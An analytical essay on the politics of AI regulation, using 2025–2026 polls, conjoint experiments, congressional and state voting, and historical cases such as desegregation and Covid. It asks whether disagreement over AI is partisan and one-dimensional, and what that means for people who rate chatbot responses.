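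AI seems to have mattered more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters in the November 2026 midterms. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, an NBC News exit poll found that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. These figures measure how important the issue was to voters, not which side they took. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building data centers nearby.

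It is also unclear whether voters see AI as one party's issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats on the issue in September 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, leaving fewer than half who might favor one party over the other.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Their win partly tests how much confidence in the government depends on who governs. If Democrats' confidence rises in 2027 before any new AI law passes, their views of regulation itself have probably not changed. The effect on confidence could be small because Trump will still be president.

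### Younger adults are more pessimistic but less protective

Age can matter more than party. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. That 22-point gap is almost four times the gap between the parties. Younger voters were also less likely to call regulation urgent (69% versus 84%).

Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

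Younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older adults but less eager for regulation, which is hard to explain with a single dimension running from enthusiasm for AI to fear of it. People who expect AI to do harm generally want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. If one dimension explained both opinions, younger adults should be more eager for regulation. At least one other difference between the generations must be involved, perhaps in how much they value innovation or trust the government. The age comparison is imperfect because it combines several surveys, and the Fox News poll covered only registered voters.

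### An experiment with three features of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested several preferences at once with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare. Each proposal had three features:

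- its aim, which was either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation
- who would write the rules, either governments or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but these effects were about a quarter as large.

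In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the 12-point gap understates the preference for safety. It implies that when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose governments over firms, and international over national rules, about 53% of the time. A 53% share could mean that people are deeply divided or that hardly anyone cares. Careless answers also pull these shares towards 50%. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them changed the results little.

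Left-wing and right-wing participants made similar choices. As Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted, people on the left preferred government rules more strongly than people on the right, but the difference was modest. Ideology didn't predict general support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a risk had a noticeably stronger preference for safety, and people who favored international cooperation in general were more likely to want international rules for AI.

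This is good evidence that a preference for safety over innovation doesn't depend much on economic ideology, but weaker evidence about American parties. The researchers measured ideology with three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, but Democrats and Republicans also differ on many other issues, including cooperation with other countries. The researchers also combined all seven countries for this comparison, and only 14% of participants were American. If left and right differed by 20 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined difference would be about three points.

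Participants with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety about 8.5 points less strongly than people with none of these, and preferred government rules about 8.6 points more strongly. If attitudes varied along a single dimension from light to heavy regulation, we would expect this group to lean the same way on both. But some of this apparent class difference may come from combining countries. About 35% of Chinese and 48% of Indian participants had high incomes, compared with about 13% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Preferences for safety were weakest in China and India, and the preference for government rules was strongest in China.

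The same data could better test how many dimensions there are. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the appeal of safety hardly depended on whether governments or firms would write the rules, but this doesn't show whether the people who prefer safety also prefer government rules. If half of the participants wanted safety and government rules while the other half wanted innovation and rules written by firms, the average safety effect would still be the same whoever wrote the rules, even though one dimension separated everyone. Since each person made nine choices, researchers could estimate whether people who prefer safety also tend to prefer government rules.

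### Attitudes to legal rules in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023 to study how attitudes to AI depend on each other. They fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects survey answers with arrows. If we know the answers that point directly to a given answer, such as support for legal rules, the answers further back don't improve our prediction of it. A program searched for the arrows that best fit the data, but the researchers allowed arrows from politics to attitudes and not the reverse, so the arrows don't prove causation.

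Cremaschi and colleagues report that voting intention explained 13.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements for AI, and that opinions on whether the EU's planned rules were strict enough explained 32.9%. These are probably shares of the variation in their model's predictions, which is much smaller than the variation in people's answers. They can't be shares of the variation in people's answers, because the model estimates that 94% of left-wing voters, 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else supported legal requirements. Differences this small account for at most 3% of the variation in a yes-or-no answer, whatever the sizes of the groups. Opinions on strictness account for between 4% and 5%. The published percentages can rank the predictors of a given answer, but they overstate how much politics mattered.

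Voting intention was almost no help to the model in predicting whether people feared losing control of AI, or whether they saw it as a risk or an opportunity. It also did not help predict whether people thought the EU's rules were too strict or too lenient. Germans disagreed considerably about the rules, which 32% considered not strict enough, 49% appropriate and 11% too strict. Their views varied with how much they feared losing control of AI. Among those who feared it most, 48% wanted stricter rules, compared with 17% of those who feared it least.

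Fear hardly affected whether people wanted legal requirements at all. Support for them was 92% among those who considered the EU's rules appropriate and 93% among those who wanted stricter ones. Almost everyone accepted that there should be rules, but people disagreed over how strict to make them. Asking only whether they wanted legal requirements would have missed most of this disagreement.

These opinions were probably unstable. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU regulation whose strictness they were judging, and the survey predates much of the public debate about AI. The lack of a party divide in Germany in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what happens once parties take clear positions.

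### A large majority can hide several dimensions

If 80% of people support each of three safeguards, the other 20% may be the same people each time. One dimension, from less to more protective, would then describe everyone, and 80% would support all three. If the opinions are unrelated, only 51% would support all three, and we would need three dimensions to describe who disagrees with what. Support for each safeguard is 80% in both cases, and the party gaps are also the same if each party's support doesn't vary between safeguards.

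Counting the dimensions of public disagreement would require many answers from each person, as it would for annotators. Factor analysis, which estimates the shared components behind people's answers, would work best on disputed questions such as pace, international coordination and strictness, because questions that nearly everyone answers the same way add little information.

Even a clear result on attitudes to regulation would not show how people want a model to respond. Someone may want strict controls on AI companies because they fear losing control of powerful systems, yet want their own chatbot to answer every medical question without a warning. Another person may oppose regulation and still choose a chatbot that refuses to discuss sex with their children. We therefore can't infer from Democrats' greater concern about the pace of AI that they want more cautious chatbots than Republicans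 do.

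## Would the one-dimensional pattern of legislatures carry over to disputes about AI?

Most of the forces that push votes in Congress toward one dimension are absent when annotators compare chatbot responses. Annotators have no party leaders, don't vote on bundled bills and don't face elections. But party leaders can also make an issue partisan among the public by taking opposite sides on it, and they could still do so with AI.

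### Whips, agendas and elections

Party discipline can make members vote against their own opinions. Suppose everyone to the left of 0 on a left–right scale prefers a bill to current law, and everyone to the right prefers current law. Democratic leaders support the bill and can get their members as far right as 0.2 to vote for it. Republican leaders oppose it and can get their members as far left as −0.2 to vote against it. A Democrat at 0.1 then votes yes and a Republican at −0.1 votes no, although each would rather do the opposite.

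The two parties now have different cutting points. In *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) used the distance between such points to estimate how far leaders could sway members, and the leaders' own votes to infer the direction of that pressure. They attribute about 65% of the polarization in congressional voting in 2018 to party discipline. The true share may be lower, because anything else that makes party colleagues vote alike on a bill, such as shared donors, would also separate the cutting points. Polarization isn't the same as low dimensionality, but in simulations by Aldrich and colleagues, a wide gap between parties was enough to make one dimension fit the votes. Discipline was also at its weakest in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the second dimension was only beginning to lose importance.

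Annotators have no party whips telling them how to vote. The nearest equivalent is the written guidelines that developers give them, but if everyone on a project gets the same guidelines, these should make annotators agree more rather than split them into two camps.

Leaders also decide what members vote on. *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, which covers the House from 1875 to 1997, argues that this control can make a Congress with many dimensions look more one-dimensional. Leaders have good reason to hold back bills that would split their own party, and the bills that remain tend to divide the parties.

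Developers also set an agenda by choosing which prompts and responses annotators see, but they have no similar reason to avoid questions that would split Democrats. Users ask about whatever they like. The number of possible responses is also practically unlimited, whereas a legislature has narrowed its options to two by the time it votes. One pair of responses may differ mainly in length and the next mainly in tone, so a person's choices can depend on unrelated tastes.

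Members of Congress bargain with the same colleagues for years. A member who doesn't care about sugar subsidies may vote for them in return for support on a highway bill. If the same coalition keeps making such trades, votes on sugar and highways will be correlated even though members' opinions on the two are unrelated. Annotators usually work alone and have nothing to trade.

Finally, activists, donors and primary voters tend to favor candidates who hold the party's whole set of positions. This may be partly why one dimension explained state legislators' answers to Broockman's survey much better than citizens', though legislators also know more about politics. Developers recruit annotators for their language skills or expertise, not for their loyalty to a set of positions. People who argue about AI for a living, such as campaigners and company policy staff, may be more like legislators.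 They often choose their jobs because of their views and constantly hear each other's arguments, so their disagreements could easily be more one-dimensional than those of users.

### Forty provisions, one vote

Bundling provisions into one bill can make votes much easier to predict from left–right position. Suppose a bill has 40 provisions, and left–right position explains 14% of the variation in opinion on each one, as Lauderdale and colleagues estimated for Americans' policy opinions. Suppose also that the other 86% is unrelated from one provision to the next. If people vote on each provision separately, knowing which half of the left–right line someone is on lets us predict 62% of their votes. If people instead cast one vote on the whole bill, based on the sum of their 40 opinions, the same knowledge lets us predict 88% of votes.

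The people and their opinions are the same whether they vote on bundles of issues or cast 40 separate votes. Bundling makes their votes look about as one-dimensional as those in Congress because the unrelated parts of their opinions mostly cancel out. Forty judgments of chatbot responses are like the 40 separate votes, so we should expect them to look much less one-dimensional than the bundled votes.

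The calculation assumes that opinions follow bell curves and that every provision moves policy in the same direction. If instead 30 provisions move it left and 10 move it right, we can predict 79% of the votes on the whole bill from people's left–right positions. If the bill is an even compromise, with 20 provisions in each direction, those positions don't help us predict the votes. Bundling therefore makes voting more one-dimensional mainly when one side writes the bundle.

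In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that bundled several policies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it combined a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models with independent safety audits, protection for whistleblowers, tougher penalties for fraud and money for education. Someone could easily like the audits but dislike the freeze.

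Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have had to go to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills. Obernolte said in September that Congress could recombine them for a single vote in December. If members cast recorded votes on the separate bills as well as the combined one, we could see how much bundling changes the voting pattern.

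### How civil rights and Covid became partisan

Issues can also become partisan among people who have no leaders to obey. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, traced how this happened with racial desegregation, using votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and surveys of the public. In their account, party leaders first move apart on the issue, then the public notices where each party stands, then people who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less, and finally the two parties' supporters come to hold different views.

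Just after the Second World War, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on desegregation than Democrats. That began to change in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced many northern Republicans in the Senate. The public was slow to notice. In a 1960 survey on which party was more likely to make sure Black people got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 23% named the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. Supporters of the two parties moved sharply apart in the 1960s and continued to do so in the 1970s, when racial issues were less prominent.

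Carmines and Stimson's evidence that the public followed the Senate is more convincing than their estimate that it did so after about four years. The estimate comes from a single issue, and they had to fill in the years for which they had no surveys. They also settled on a four-year lag when they already knew that the Senate had first moved in 1959 and the public in 1963.

The process can take weeks, as it did with Covid. In mid-March 2020, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the coronavirus a major threat to the health of the US population. By July, the figures were 85% and 46%. The gap on restrictions also widened. Between early April and early May, the share of Democrats who worried more about states lifting restrictions too quickly than too slowly rose from 81% to 87%, while the share of Republicans fell from 51% to 47%.

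| Question | Date in 2020 | Democrats | Republicans | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The virus is a major threat to public health | March | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| | July | 85% | 46% | 17% |
| States may lift restrictions too quickly | April | 81% | 51% | 10% |
| | May | 87% | 47% | 18% |

The last column uses the same method as the earlier table of opinions on AI, where the highest figure was also 7%. By this measure, the most partisan of those AI questions is about as partisan as the threat of Covid was in mid-March 2020. But Covid was a new issue then, while chatbots had been widely discussed for almost four years by the time of the AI poll.

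Leaders' messages probably don't explain all of the Covid gap, because the virus first hit hardest in big cities, where more Democrats live. Gaps can also narrow. Pew found that between June and August 2020, the share of people who regularly wore masks in stores rose from 76% to 92% among Democrats and from 53% to 76% among Republicans.

### What party leaders would have to do

For AI to follow the same path, leaders would have to disagree consistently enough for most people to know what each party wants. So far, a voter who followed the news would struggle to say whether Republicans favor tight or loose control of AI. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. But Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that six months later his administration asked developers to submit advanced models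 for voluntary government review before release. It also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. Members of both parties challenged the controls, and the administration lifted them by the end of the month.

Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes a clearer divide, with Republicans and much of the technology industry against Democrats and civil liberties groups. The public could come to see the dispute this way too. But Carmines and Stimson stress that politicians send far more signals than the public can absorb, and that people ignore most of them. To last, a signal has to change how people feel about the parties.

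Even a partisan split over AI regulation might not affect how people judge chatbot responses, because people would first need to learn which kind of response their side prefers. This is easy to imagine with political slant. In July 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Party leaders seem less likely to tell people how many warnings to expect in an answer about ibuprofen, although few people would have guessed in January 2020 that masks would become a party issue.

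### Ninety-nine senators against a moratorium

The best-known vote on AI in Congress did not split along party lines. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the Senate's version of the moratorium would only have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, and Republican Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep it.

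We can learn almost nothing about the number of dimensions from this vote. NOMINATE drops votes where the losing side has less than 2.5% of the vote, which in a full Senate means fewer than three senators. A model with any number of dimensions could place the senators anywhere, put the cutting line beyond all of them and still classify 99 votes correctly. That is no better than guessing that everyone voted with the majority.

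Lopsided votes are common in the Senate. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) classifies 27% of votes in the 2021–22 Senate as strongly bipartisan votes in favor, even though the parties were far apart on much else. A single lopsided vote on AI doesn't show that the issue is unusually free of party conflict.

The vote also doesn't show that 99 senators had the same opinion. The Republican Ted Cruz was the moratorium's main champion, but since Tillis was the only one to vote for keeping it, Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal. StateScoop reports that the moratorium had lost nearly all its support before the vote. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* describes how Cruz had agreed with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed. Blackburn then offered the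 amendment to remove it.

Senators also had different reasons for voting to remove the AI moratorium. Some Republicans wanted to protect their own states' AI laws or worried about internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that removing the moratorium would allow Congress to work on a national framework. A senator who wanted national rules to replace state laws and one who wanted to leave everything to the states could both vote to remove it.

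Later the same day, the Senate passed the whole budget bill by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Every Democrat and three Republicans voted against it. If the moratorium had stayed in and the votes had not changed, nearly all Republicans would have voted for a bill that restricted state AI laws, and all Democrats would have voted against it. AI would then have looked like a party issue only because senators had not voted on it separately.

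Congress has since produced little else to analyze. A second attempt to attach a ban on state AI laws to unrelated legislation also failed, and PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that Republican leaders then hoped to combine the ban with popular bills on children's online safety. The House Science Committee approved its share of the Obernolte–Trahan package in July 2026, but none of those bills had reached the floor by mid-September. The Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena at that time that he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the floor.

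### State lawmakers split on some AI bills

State legislatures have voted on AI more often, and whether the votes follow party depends on the bill. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied more than 1,700 individual votes on 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022. They found some evidence that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills protecting consumers from AI. They found no clear party pattern on other AI bills, which mostly aimed at economic development.

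*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines four laws from the same period. Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature voted unanimously to make software that assesses defendants before trial open to inspection, but only after the sponsors dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In Illinois, a 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews had broad support. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but some of its vocal opponents supported limits on facial recognition the next year.

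These legislators seem to have responded less to AI than to the older dispute each bill resembled. Jacobson and colleagues argue that both parties supported AI bills on transparency but split over those on racial bias or stronger regulation. The evidence covers only four bills, all of which passed, so we can't tell how typical this is. But in a legislature where most older disputes already fall along one dimension, AI bills could fall along it too, simply by resembling those disputes.

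More recent laws also show both agreement and division. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026. By then, 69% of states under full Democratic control and 61% of those under full Republican control had passed at least one. Laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, spread from two Democratic states in 2025 to six Democratic and eight Republican states in 2026. Most require warnings that the chatbot isn't human and rules for handling self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties split over how strictly to verify ages and how much control to give parents.

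Companion chatbot laws are the closest lawmakers have come to voting on how a chatbot should behave, and so far the parties have disagreed more about how to enforce these laws than about the behavior they require. Laws on the most advanced models are more partisan. Democrats controlled California and New York, which passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois, where a similar bill had cleared the legislature by mid-2026.

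Counts of laws are weaker evidence than roll calls, because states led by either party could pass chatbot laws even if every vote within each state followed party lines. Sponsorship gives a partial check, but the results depend on which sponsors are counted. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found that Democrats introduced 173 of the 260 AI measures it counted in 2025, Republicans introduced 84, and only three were bipartisan. Among the AI laws that states enacted that year, Brennen found that 32% had sponsors from both parties, but only 11% did when he counted primary sponsors alone. The share with sponsors from both parties barely changed in 2026, even though the parties were working on more of the same subjects.

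### Early signs of a party divide

If AI follows the path of desegregation, the public's view of where the parties stand should change before its own opinions do. Pollsters could measure this by asking which party wants stricter limits on AI and taking the difference between the shares naming each party. In 1960, the difference on desegregation was about one percentage point. A large and growing difference on AI would mean that people had started to notice the parties' positions, but not necessarily that they had adopted them.

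The next sign would be people's views on taxes or guns beginning to predict their views on several AI questions, probably first among those who follow politics closely. A wider party gap on one AI question would not be enough, because that question may have become a test of support for the president. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether they were changing their minds about AI or changing parties.

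For the pattern to carry over to chatbot behavior, party would have to predict people's choices even on nonpolitical questions, such as how much a chatbot should warn users about a medicine. To test how easily this might happen, researchers could tell some participants that Democrats want chatbots to give more warnings, tell others that Republicans do, and tell a third group nothing. Everyone would then compare the same responses. If the labels hardly affected their choices, a party divide over regulation would be less likely to spread to views on chatbot responses.

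In Congress, the first test may be the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules from the Obernolte–Trahan draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. A party-line vote on the bill could reflect the old dispute over state laws or the Democrats' new control of the agenda. There would be stronger evidence of a one-dimensional pattern if the parties also split over limiting chip exports to China, a policy that both parties' House leaders supported in November 2026, and if the same members broke with their party on both issues.
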